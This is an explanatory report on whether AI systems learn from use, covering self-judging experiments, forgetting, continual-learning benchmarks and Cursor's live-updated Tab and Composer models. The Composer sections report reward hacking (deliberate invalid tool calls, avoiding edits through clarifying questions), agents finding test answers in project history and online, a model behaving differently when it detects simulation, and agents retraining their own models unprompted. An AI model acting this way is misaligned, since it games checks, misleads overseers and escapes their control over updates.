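| Who decided what to learn from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The shop's true score | 63 |
| The user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model, without the user's reaction | 27 |
| The model, with the user's reaction | 23 |
| Nobody (no learning) | 14 |

The models that judged their own work improved quickly at first, then got worse. Those without user input averaged 55 by day 7, but by day 14 every self-judging model had fallen below its day-7 score. In the year-long runs, self-judging models that also received user input peaked at about 52 around day 6, were back to 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5. One model trained on true outcomes reached 64 in two weeks and was still at 61 on day 365.

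The decline most likely came from what the models were learning, since between 17% and 47% of the lessons that self-judging models accepted were failed attempts. Overwriting is a less likely cause, because adapters designed to protect old learning should have prevented it. Kongsilp tried four such designs, including one that froze each adapter after two days and added a new one, and performance declined in the second week with all four. The comparison with true outcomes is imperfect, however, because the self-judging models also got second tries at failed tasks and an extra form of training based on them.

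Kongsilp then gave the decision to a separate frozen model that read the user's reaction. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly. The second version faced more realistic users and mistook polite goodbyes for success. In one case the learning model bought nothing, the shopper thanked it warmly for trying, and the failed attempt became a lesson. Three of five models collapsed after the first night. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this check, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 for two weeks, close to the 63 reached using true outcomes. But clear approval was rare, so these models had only about two lessons a day. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons Kongsilp does not know, even though their lessons were still mostly correct.

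Even an accurate reading of users' reactions cannot reveal what the users never knew. In a customer-service test, simulated customers could not see whether the agent had changed the booking or order correctly, and often thanked it when it had not, so 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. Models with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4% on the exam.

Even perfect judging did not fully solve the problem there. The same size of model fell from 23% to 13% overall when it learned only from true successes. About three-quarters of the lessons concerned airline tasks, where the model already did best. Airline scores rose from 28% to 35%, while scores in telecom, which the model never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each setup had only three runs and the exams were small, but telecom scores fell in all six runs with perfect judging, across both model sizes. This looks much more like classic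 forgetting than the decline in WebShop does.

In 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 models with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven had final scores of 3 or below.

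The results come from very small models and simulated users, and the skill the models learned in WebShop was narrow. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, the model completed a purchase in 99% of exam tasks, up from 19%, but the purchases matched the requests no better than before. A larger model might judge itself better and learn something subtler. Still, only the self-judging models in this study direct their own learning under the working definition, because they choose their lessons. They did much worse than models with an accurate outside judge. Letting a model make more decisions could therefore make a system more self-directed but less durable.

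### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton regards catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm.

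The best evidence for that algorithm concerns loss of plasticity, in which standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this problem and showed that their algorithm, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values, maintained plasticity indefinitely in tests based on image recognition and reinforcement learning. But they explicitly distinguish loss of plasticity from catastrophic forgetting. A network could remain fully able to learn while losing everything it learned last month. Resetting little-used units might even make forgetting worse, if some of them store a skill the model rarely needs.

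*The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk by Sutton, describes a more direct answer from Oak Lab's broader programme, in which the system learns a separate step size for every weight. In the two-weight example, if *w* moved a hundred times more slowly than *v*, training on task B would leave the answer to task A at 5.96 instead of 4. This could work in principle, but the system would have to find suitable step sizes for billions of weights with no information about which old abilities it will need.

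In their slides *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Sutton, Dohare and colleagues argue that better algorithms are "not hard to find" once researchers look for them. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) were more cautious in an earlier paper, *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, where they called forgetting poorly understood and argued that it was still unclear how to measure it. Sutton may well be right that forgetting is curable, but demonstrating this on a large language model would be much stronger evidence than preserving plasticity.

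### Results that would show the obstacle falling

The length of a run is the easiest thing to check. Kongsilp's year of nightly updates is impressive, but it was one run on one kind of task with a perfect judge. Several runs of hundreds of updates across varied work, with old skills retested throughout, would be much stronger evidence. The tests should include abilities the model does not practise, because those are the ones that declined in the customer-service experiment.

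Model size also matters, but it could help or hurt. Larger models have more room for new knowledge and may be better judges of their own work, but Transformer reports some evidence that they forget more. The sleep results only cover models with up to 8 billion weights. Success at a hundred billion or more would remove much of the doubt about whether such methods scale.

Retention of safety training should be measured separately. A user who wanted malware is unlikely to approve of a refusal, so a system that learns from user approval may get little training in refusing. TRACE, the benchmark that Paula and colleagues adapted, already measures changes in both safety and general ability. A convincing study would repeat such tests after every update and report the worst result as well as the average.

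Learning from live data would be the hardest test, because real users are inconsistent, sometimes malicious, and often wrong about whether a task succeeded. Composer shows that a company can update a model from live use, but its engineers still repair the reward when the model exploits it. A stronger result would be months of learning from real users without such repairs, checked against outcomes the users could not see.

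### From laboratory to product

A method that passed all these tests could still be years from a product. The developer would have to make it work at a much larger scale, test a model that changes after each test, and find a way to undo harmful updates. Methods that alter the architecture, such as Hope's, may also require a new model or a costly conversion. Keeping separate weights for each user would make the model more expensive to serve.

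It could also take only months. A company can sell a model that learns without solving forgetting in general, by keeping the base model frozen, putting new learning in an adapter, and discarding the adapter when its scores fall. Google already lets customers tune Gemini models with adapters, and Composer's developers can already replace a live model's weights every few hours. Start-ups are also working on the problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of Engram say they aim to get new knowledge "deeply into the weights". Companies may also test a method privately long before they publish it, so the paper could appear shortly before the product, or after it.

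## Do benchmarks show systems improving with experience?

If a company deployed a model that kept learning, the model's performance should improve with use. Most published benchmark scores could not show this improvement, because evaluators normally restart the system for each problem, so nothing it does on one problem can help with the next. They also average the results, and an average doesn't show whether the system did better on later problems than on earlier ones. When a new model scores higher than an old one, its developer probably trained it better before release.

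In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of an August talk, Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley compares existing tests to watching a person do one thing after another and pretending they forget everything in between. Asawa says that giving a model the problems from an existing test in sequence would not help. Solving one mathematics competition problem, for example, is little help with the next, because the problems have no common structure. A test of learning needs problems that share something the system can discover along the way.

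### Six sequences with something to discover

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), released in June, is such a test. It has 301 problems in six sequences, and two or three specialists checked each sequence for realism. To stop a model from relying on what it already knows, the researchers invented a disease and a furniture retailer, and disguised the column names in a real database.

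| Task | Problems | What there is to learn | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping radio channels | 90 | All the transmitters, including silent ones | More transmitters come on air |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | Where things are in the code and how to run its tests | A second project replaces the first |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies | Each study has different variables and a different bias |
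| Querying a database | 40 | What the tables and columns mean | A migration after question 20 |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed weaknesses | The opponent switches, and two return |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and the effect of prices | Data comes from a different shop each year |

In the database task, the system answers questions about Amazon products and reviews. It has to find out that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and that prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars elsewhere. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer scores 1 minus the share of those queries used, and a wrong one scores zero. A system that remembers the layout can count the verified electronics purchases with one query and score 0.93, while one with no memory of it has to use queries to rediscover it.

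The migration renames a table, splits some dates into separate columns, and adds a column of updated electronics prices next to the old price column. These changes make the system's old notes partly wrong, and it has to identify which parts.

### How the gain metric works

Asawa and colleagues run each system in two ways. In the first, it carries whatever it has kept from one problem to the next. In the second, they wipe it back to its original state between problems. The gain on a problem is

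gain = reward with experience − reward without experience.

The subtraction removes differences in difficulty between problems and in ability between systems. Because the six tasks use different scales, the researchers also divide by the room each system had to improve:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without).

Suppose a system averages 0.30 without experience and 0.44 with it, out of a maximum of 1.0. It gained 0.14 of a possible 0.70, or 20%.

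The maximum on the database task requires answering all 40 questions without making any queries, which no system could do, however skilled, so the result doesn't mean the system learned only a fifth of what it could have. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark, is working on human baselines for some tasks, which should make the percentages easier to interpret.

A system can also improve a lot and still perform poorly. Of the 12 systems tested on the survival task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain but the lowest final score, because its starting score was very low. For this reason the researchers also report normalised reward, which compares every system with the same baseline, GPT-5.4 without experience.

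### Plain context against dedicated memory

The simplest systems kept the whole history in the model's context, and the notepad systems had the model maintain its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook after each problem. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that condense long conversations. The table gives rewards and gains as normalised percentages, first from the paper and then from Snorkel AI's public leaderboard as of 25 November 2026.

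| Model | How it kept experience | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full context | 22.3 / 19.6 | 25.4 / 24.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 / 18.5 | 23.9 / 24.1 | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 / 13.2 | 18.2 / 18.2 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full context | 20.1 / 18.9 | 20.1 / 18.9 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 / 14.8 | 20.2 / 22.4 | $18.3 |
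| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 / 5.7 | 14.6 / 12.0 | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 / 6.6 | 8.6 / 7.7 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 / 10.4 | 7.8 / 15.6 | $14.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Full context | 10.2 / 18.3 | 19.5 / 19.5 | $49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Full context | 8.0 / 9.2 | 16.4 / 15.5 | $7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 / 0.3 | 9.4 / 8.1 | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full context | −5.6 / −7.6 | 6.2 / 3.6 | $15.2 |

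Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context came first on both measures in the paper. With GPT-5.4, ACE cost more than three times as much as plain context and achieved less than half the gain. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems, which is right for the top of the table but too strong as a general rule. Mem0 matched plain context on gain in the paper, at the same cost, and is ahead of it on the leaderboard. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did better than plain context. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with plain context.

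Most of the leaderboard's figures are within about three points of the paper's, but a few differ a lot. On the leaderboard, the gain for GPT-5.4 with a notepad is twice as large, and the reward for Claude Opus 4.7 is 8 points higher. The raw radio results are identical in both places, so the differences must come from the other tasks or from the scaling. A forecaster tracking this benchmark should use only one of the two sources to avoid mistaking these differences for progress.

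Memory sometimes hurt performance. Over the 120 poker hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (a standard opening bet) when it played each hand from scratch, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Asawa thinks a model may be confident in what it has already written down and find it harder to revise when new information arrives.

Agents also failed by overreacting to recent feedback. One agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales for five years. When its overall score fell from 0.945 to 0.936, it switched to forecasting growth of about 16% a year.

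### Results for newer models

The leaderboard still has the paper's 12 systems, and none uses a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4. It has no results for the Claude Fable or GPT-6 models, although Snorkel AI lists both families on other benchmarks. Their general ability may not predict their gains, because Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Epoch AI, a research group, has tested Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that uses repeated playthroughs of a card game. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing normal runs with runs that have something removed. Since September 2026, it has analysed the learning results internally instead of publishing them as charts.

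*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, tests Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Its 120 tasks each consist of five linked assignments, and an agent must pass one to unlock the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it got feedback and a second attempt. That difference shows the value of feedback and a retry, but not whether earlier tasks helped with later ones. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring this would take a matched run that resets the agent's stored knowledge before each task.

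Anyone searching for newer results is likely to find CL-bench, a different benchmark. It is easy to confuse with *Continual Learning Bench*, whose listing for ICML, a machine-learning conference, shortens the name to "CL-Bench". CL-bench tests whether a model can apply new knowledge that the evaluators put in its context, so a higher score would be evidence of better in-context learning.

### Improvement with the weights fixed

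All 12 systems on Continual Learning Bench kept their weights fixed, so the gains in the table came from context or external memory and are not evidence that systems update their weights after deployment. A much higher score next year could also come from context or memory alone.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an agent acquires skills in an unfamiliar environment. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an agent that runs on a frozen model and keeps everything it learns in a directory of scripts and notes that a person can read. Out-of-date notes could make the agent worse at a new task, much as happened in the poker games.

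The benchmark allows systems that update their weights. Asawa said the team had not tested any because few could yet learn well enough on realistic tasks, and because the team lacked the chips. Asawa expects such methods to work best in the long run, after a year or two of easier improvements to context and memory. The current sequences may favour systems that simply keep their full history in context, since they contain only 12 to 120 problems and a longer history is harder to keep in context.

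### Retention and adaptability

A system's overall gain may not show whether it adapts quickly or remembers for a long time. Asawa and colleagues split the gain into stability, the gain on the first problem after each change in conditions, and plasticity, the gain on all later problems. GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no stability, so nearly all its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

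Stability on the database task depends on a single question, repeated over five runs, because only two of the 40 questions open a new phase and the first of those comes before the system has any experience. Even if the system remembers perfectly, stability can add only a few points to the total.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory designs on two kinds of task sequence covering coding, research and language understanding. Controlled sequences were built so that solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks could be reused later, while ordinary sequences did not guarantee this. The designs were hard to tell apart on the ordinary sequences, but the controlled ones showed more clearly how well each adapted. On the ordinary sequences and on tasks held back from the learning phase, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

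A lack of improvement on a "lifelong learning" test may therefore mean only that there was nothing worth reusing from earlier tasks. A large gain on tasks designed to be linked may not carry over to ordinary work, where consecutive tasks often have little in common. Shu and colleagues also tested only memory outside the weights, so their results are about how to design notes.

Two later projects examine retention more closely. *EvoLink-Bench* (November 2026) varies how much other work comes between practice and the later test, and whether that test comes from another benchmark. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding, 2026) uses methods from psychology to test when six memory systems update a fact, keep it, or treat it as uncertain.

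### When changing the weights helps

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., July 2026) did include weight updates. It compared eight methods across four kinds of change, mostly on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods, GEPA and ACE, left the weights unchanged. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions. The other methods included reinforcement learning and self-distillation, which trains the model on new material while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version.

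| What changed | Test | Methods that changed the weights | Methods that changed instructions or notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill needed | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Individual facts | Wikipedia facts over three updates | Reinforcement learning improved modestly without losing stable facts | GEPA learned the most new facts but damaged stable ones |
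| A slow, noisy trend | Share-price moves after annual reports, 2015–2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% accuracy on later years | Accuracy on later years fell |
| The surroundings, through the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email app | Training on a stronger agent's successes helped | An ACE playbook helped too |

The case for changing the weights looks strongest when a model has to learn several different skills or combine many weak clues. The share-price result is the less convincing of the two, because by the end few later years remained to test on. Notes also helped in the email app, where a playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. That result doesn't show which approach is better, because the playbook was tested on a 32-billion-weight model and the weight training on the 8-billion-weight one.

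Changed facts are harder to handle. Self-distillation did best on new skills but did badly on changed facts. Its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Self-distillation pulls a model towards its old answers, which is a problem when some of them are now wrong. So where a weight update is needed, the right kind depends on what has changed.

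Harrington and colleagues conclude that changing instructions alone is insufficient in most settings. Their evidence supports this for a small model that answers without extended reasoning, but a frontier model would probably make better use of notes. The eight methods also did not include looking facts up, the obvious way to deal with a Wikipedia page that has changed. Until someone repeats the comparison with lookup included and a stronger model, the finding is weak evidence that commercial developers will have to update weights.

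### A comparison that could locate the learning

The gain metric cannot show whether an improvement came from weight changes or from notes, because its reset removes both. A third run would separate the two. After the system has gained experience, the evaluator clears its context and memory but leaves its current weights in place. The table shows two possible outcomes for the earlier example.

| Weights | Context and memory | If the learning is in notes | If most of it is in the weights |
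|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| After experience | Kept | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| After experience | Removed | 0.30 | 0.40 |

If a system's score rises from 0.30 to 0.44 with experience, an evaluator can look for the source of the gain by retesting the system without its saved notes or earlier context. A drop back to 0.30 would mean the improvement came from the notes or context. A score of 0.40 would mean that 0.10 of the 0.14 gain remained without them, which suggests that the weights changed. The retest should use new problems of the same kind, so that the system cannot score well by repeating old answers. The evaluator should also retest unrelated abilities to check for forgetting.

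A test of learning from experience needs a control copy that starts from the same weights and gets the same routine updates, but no relevant experience. Without it, an ordinary new version released halfway through the test could look like learning. Repeated runs also matter, because a difference of a few points is well within the noise on Continual Learning Bench.

Removing all of an agent's memory takes more than deleting its chat history. In the furniture task, for example, agents can save code and trained forecasting models in their workspace, and these would still work after the chat history was deleted. *SCLATE* (2026) offers software for running unmodified agents, with their memory systems, over simulated days or weeks, which could make such trials easier to repeat. But only the operator of a closed product can be sure that all its memory is off, so tests by outsiders are less conclusive.

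Composer could also pass this test, so a pass would not show that the model had directed the change to its weights. To establish that, the evaluator would also need the training records.

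## Which deployed products already update their weights from use?

The clearest evidence of weight updating after deployment comes from Cursor's Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and Composer, which carries out larger coding tasks. Cursor is a programming software company that SpaceX acquired in August 2026. Its engineers have described both products' training loops in unusual detail, including some of what went wrong. As of February, models' weights typically stayed frozen during use (S&P Global, 2026).

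### Tab learns when to suggest nothing

Tab predicts and displays a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Often nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far, and any suggestion is then a distraction. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a separate filter for this that scored each suggestion using 11 inputs and hid those below 15%.

Cursor instead changed the weights of Tab itself, so that the model would stop producing poor suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

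0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

Showing a suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The engineers raise the average reward, *J*, with a policy gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning (RL). Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the model takes action *a*, such as showing a particular suggestion, when the user's code is in state *s*. If *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, then

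∇*J* = average of *R*(*s*, *a*) × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Training makes each rewarded action more likely and each penalised action less likely. But the formula holds only when the average is taken over the current model's own actions. Once the weights change, the old user reactions are responses to a different model, so Cursor has to deploy the new one to collect fresh data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The training method requires this speed, so it isn't evidence that the model has taken over any decisions.

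Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, which gave it many user reactions to learn from. C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the resulting model's release to 12 September 2025. The model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. Tab had mostly learned to withhold suggestions users would reject, which is a useful but quite narrow improvement.

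Other companies could copy this loop fairly easily. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that trains the model on users' accept and reject signals. Before full deployment, an A/B test gives the original and updated models to different groups of users and compares the models' acceptance rates. GitHub's method is closer to ordinary product development. Its post on Copilot's next-edit suggestions describes training dozens of candidate models and evaluating them before a release.

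### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Live use supplies real people. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a loop they call real-time RL, in a post that *Cursor Adds Self-Hosted Agents and Real-Time RL* dates to the 26th:

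1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens from their interactions.
2. A data pipeline turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates new values for the weights.
4. Test suites, including Cursor's own CursorBench, check the new checkpoint for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys it, and the next round begins.

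A round takes about five hours, so the weights can change four times a day. Cursor serves the updated checkpoints through Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error or say how many updates produced these gains. The direction of these changes is probably right, given how many people use the product, but the first two measures depend on what users notice. A faulty edit, for example, stays in the code until somebody finds the fault. Kongsilp's simulated customers similarly missed an error when they thanked an agent that had changed their booking incorrectly.

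Live learning is also only the final stage of Composer's training. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast from spring 2026, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, calls the live stage "the cherry on top". The podcast explains why. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says people won't use a bad model, so it has to be good before it can get any feedback. Simulation also gives a more precise signal, because engineers can have the model attempt one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user's request gets only one attempt, and a failure may just mean that the request was hard. Live training also leaves chips idle for long periods.

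Still, Cassano said that Cursor was updating the model live every few hours. Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, far more than any model in the forgetting experiments. This does not show that Cursor has solved forgetting, because the work is specialised and the company released Composer 2.5 in May, so no version had to learn for a year without losing old skills.

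### Two exploits and their repairs

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail the task.

If an honest attempt at a hard task has an expected reward of −0.6, training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls are left out of the training data, so training doesn't discourage them, and they become more likely as honest attempts become rarer. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

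In the second exploit, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This exploit was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Without a fix, Composer's rate of editing would have fallen sharply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the behaviour.

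Tab's reward has a similar feature, since showing nothing earns zero and is the best choice whenever acceptance is unlikely. Tab's training is meant to produce this restraint, but too much caution would keep a coding agent from writing the code people ask for. It could also make the A/B figures look better, because a larger share of edits should survive if the model attempts only easy ones.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done, and that each exploit therefore becomes something like a bug report. That seems partly right, but in the second case engineers had to notice the falling edit rate and decide that it was a fault, because the users' reactions alone did not correct the model. A loop that ran without engineers might have kept rewarding Composer for asking questions.

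### Who decides in Composer's loop

Composer's weights change quickly, but the model has little control over how. On the grid, fixed procedures determine the data, the update and the release, while engineers set the goal. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person also approves each checkpoint, but the model does not make that decision in either case.

Models appear to be taking on more of the work around training. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 that judge other models' work and supply training rewards. Agents help generate difficult problems, launch and monitor training runs, and message a researcher if something breaks. In one training method, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a hint about a mistake, such as a list of available tools, and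 its improved predictions help train the student.

These arrangements don't yet make Composer's learning self-directed, but they could eventually. Staff still decide which weaknesses to work on, using comments, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and their own experience of the model. Much of the work also goes into the next version instead of the deployed one. A sign of change would be a derived judge that selects which user interactions to train on without staff direction, with its selections directly updating the live model's weights.

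Relying more on automatic tests would also make their flaws matter more. Robinson reports that, during training for a new model, agents searched a project's history for the solution and looked online for copies of public tests that contained the answers. Cursor now removes the history for such tests and restricts which websites the agents can reach. CursorBench uses private tasks, mostly from Cursor's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behave differently in each. A checkpoint could therefore pass its tests and still be worse for users.

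### After the SpaceX acquisition

It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour loop. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the acquisition and promised customers more capable models at lower cost, but did not mention learning from use. The announcement's web page still lists Composer beside Grok, SpaceX's own family of models. Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the product was renamed Grok Build in early December. Three searches found no later statement about whether real-time RL continues.

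The most recent direct confirmation of the live loop is Cassano's, from the spring. Robinson's talk a few months later mentions A/B tests of different checkpoints, which could be part of either a live loop or ordinary releases. It would be a little surprising if Cursor had abandoned a working system just as it gained access to far more chips. But larger models and longer tasks could have slowed the loop or made it less worthwhile, and there is not yet enough evidence to count Grok Build as a current case.

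Data from Cursor has reached Grok by a slower route. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, reported the first such model in July. In a separate post about a Grok model with 1.5 trillion weights, Elon Musk said that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into its supplementary training. At the time, fine-tuning was under way and reinforcement learning was due to begin a few days later. This is ordinary training of a new version, so it doesn't change any model already in service.

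An earlier announcement about Grok sounds closer to live learning. In February 2026, Musk promised "rapid learning" with weekly improvements based on use and feedback, according to a vendor's blog post, Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026). These improvements could come from new weights, or from better instructions or software around the model. Even if the weights were retrained weekly, we wouldn't know who picked the data and approved the result. The promise is weak evidence that use changed Grok's weights, and no evidence that Grok directed the process.

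### Separate weights for each customer

A product can also learn from one customer's use without changing the model for everyone else. One-off tuning with an adapter, which Google already offers for Gemini, does not count as learning from use. Jackson and colleagues said Cursor was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, whose coding habits may differ from the average. Those versions would come closer, because the same live loop could run separately for each organisation.

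The startup Trajectory sells continual learning as a service. AI Engineer's *Trajectory* describes software that records users' corrections, repeated requests and edits, which a company can then use to improve its models or the instructions and software around them. Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* lists Clay, Harvey, Decagon, Mercor and Rogo among the startup's customers, and cites the company as saying that some deployments are already in production. Trajectory is the best lead after Cursor, but these sources don't establish which of those customers has a live model whose weights change.

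It is also unclear whether each customer has its own weights. Simplify, a job site, describes a Trajectory system that trains many adapters at once and compares it with a framework that serves one customer at a time. Trajectory reports no loss in training rewards. Such a system would make customer-specific learning more practical because many customers could share the same machines, but it would also suit a company running many experiments for one customer.

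Trajectory's customers choose which data enters training, and they put each model update through their own tests and approval process. MediaPost reports that Trajectory trains models weekly but wants to update them hourly or after every interaction. A person could reasonably review 52 updates a year, but hourly updates would require 8,760 reviews for each model, and updates after every interaction could require millions. Trajectory could reach its goal only if customers let fixed, automatic checks, rather than a person, approve most updates.

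Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning* introduces a talk by Arjun Karanam, co-founder of Trajectory, in which Sequoia is an investor. The talk is about what to train into a model and what to leave to the surrounding software. For many companies, the software may be enough. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts more than 20 startups that depend on some form of continual learning, and finds that memory and revised instructions are arriving first. These are cheaper than weight updates and easier to inspect and undo. Gradient Flow expects weight updating to catch on first in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback, a description that fits Cursor's business.

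The number of startups building self-improving AI, or the money they raise, is a poor measure of the shift to self-directed learning. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* that investors backed another company in this field in November. A system could fit that headline by keeping better notes, without updating its weights. The same caution applies to personal assistants that adapt to their owners.

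### Practices to watch

Forecasters can look for several practices in product announcements, technical posts and customer documentation. Each has an explanation that does not involve self-directed learning.

| Practice | Evidence so far | What it would suggest | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter intervals between checkpoints | 1.5–2 hours for Tab, about five for Composer, a week for Trajectory | The company can safely replace a live model's weights | The training method needs fresh data |
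| No fixed version names | Composer's frequent updates behind Auto | A product's name no longer identifies its weights | The company changed the instructions, or sends requests to a different model |
| Customer-specific weights | Adapters for Gemini; Cursor's plans for Composer | One customer's use can change its model alone | The customer ordered a single round of tuning |
| Rollback tools | Gradient Flow lists rollback among the things companies need first | The company expects frequent updates, some of them harmful | Careful companies keep old versions anyway |
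| Release without human approval | Possible at Cursor, but unconfirmed | Updates come too fast for people to review | A fixed test approves them |

The interval between checkpoints is the easiest of these to track, but it can lengthen even when learning is advancing. Cassano expects Cursor's interval to lengthen after a period of shortening, because agents will take on longer tasks and users will take longer to react. A longer interval could then mean that the model is learning from harder work. The interval also doesn't measure how much each update changes the model, and one large update may matter more than ten small ones.

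If a company let its customers roll back each weight update separately, that would be good evidence that the weights were changing often. It would also show that a person could still undo a change after release. For Composer, Cursor and Fireworks built a system that stores complete copies of the weights and records the differences between versions. The differences can be about 20 times smaller than the full model, which makes frequent updates easier to send to distant machines. Similar records would let an operator return to an earlier version.

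Releasing updates without human approval is the practice closest to self-direction, although an update may be released because it reached a pass mark on a test rather than because a model approved it. Updates without human approval can also happen when no company has made them its policy. In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular reported in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* that agents in controlled experiments had retrained their own underlying models during routine work, without being instructed to.

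None of the five practices is enough on its own to distinguish fast retraining from self-direction. A company would also have to disclose that its training system acts on choices the deployed model makes. Those choices might include selecting more practice on a type of task it keeps failing, choosing the settings for its next update, or rejecting an update that has passed every test. A rejection would be especially informative. Fan and colleagues' model could withdraw its own edits, but a one-line rule would have made the same decisions. If a product's model sometimes overruled such a rule and turned out to be right, that would be much stronger evidence that the model was directing its learning.

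## Can outsiders detect that a deployed model is changing?

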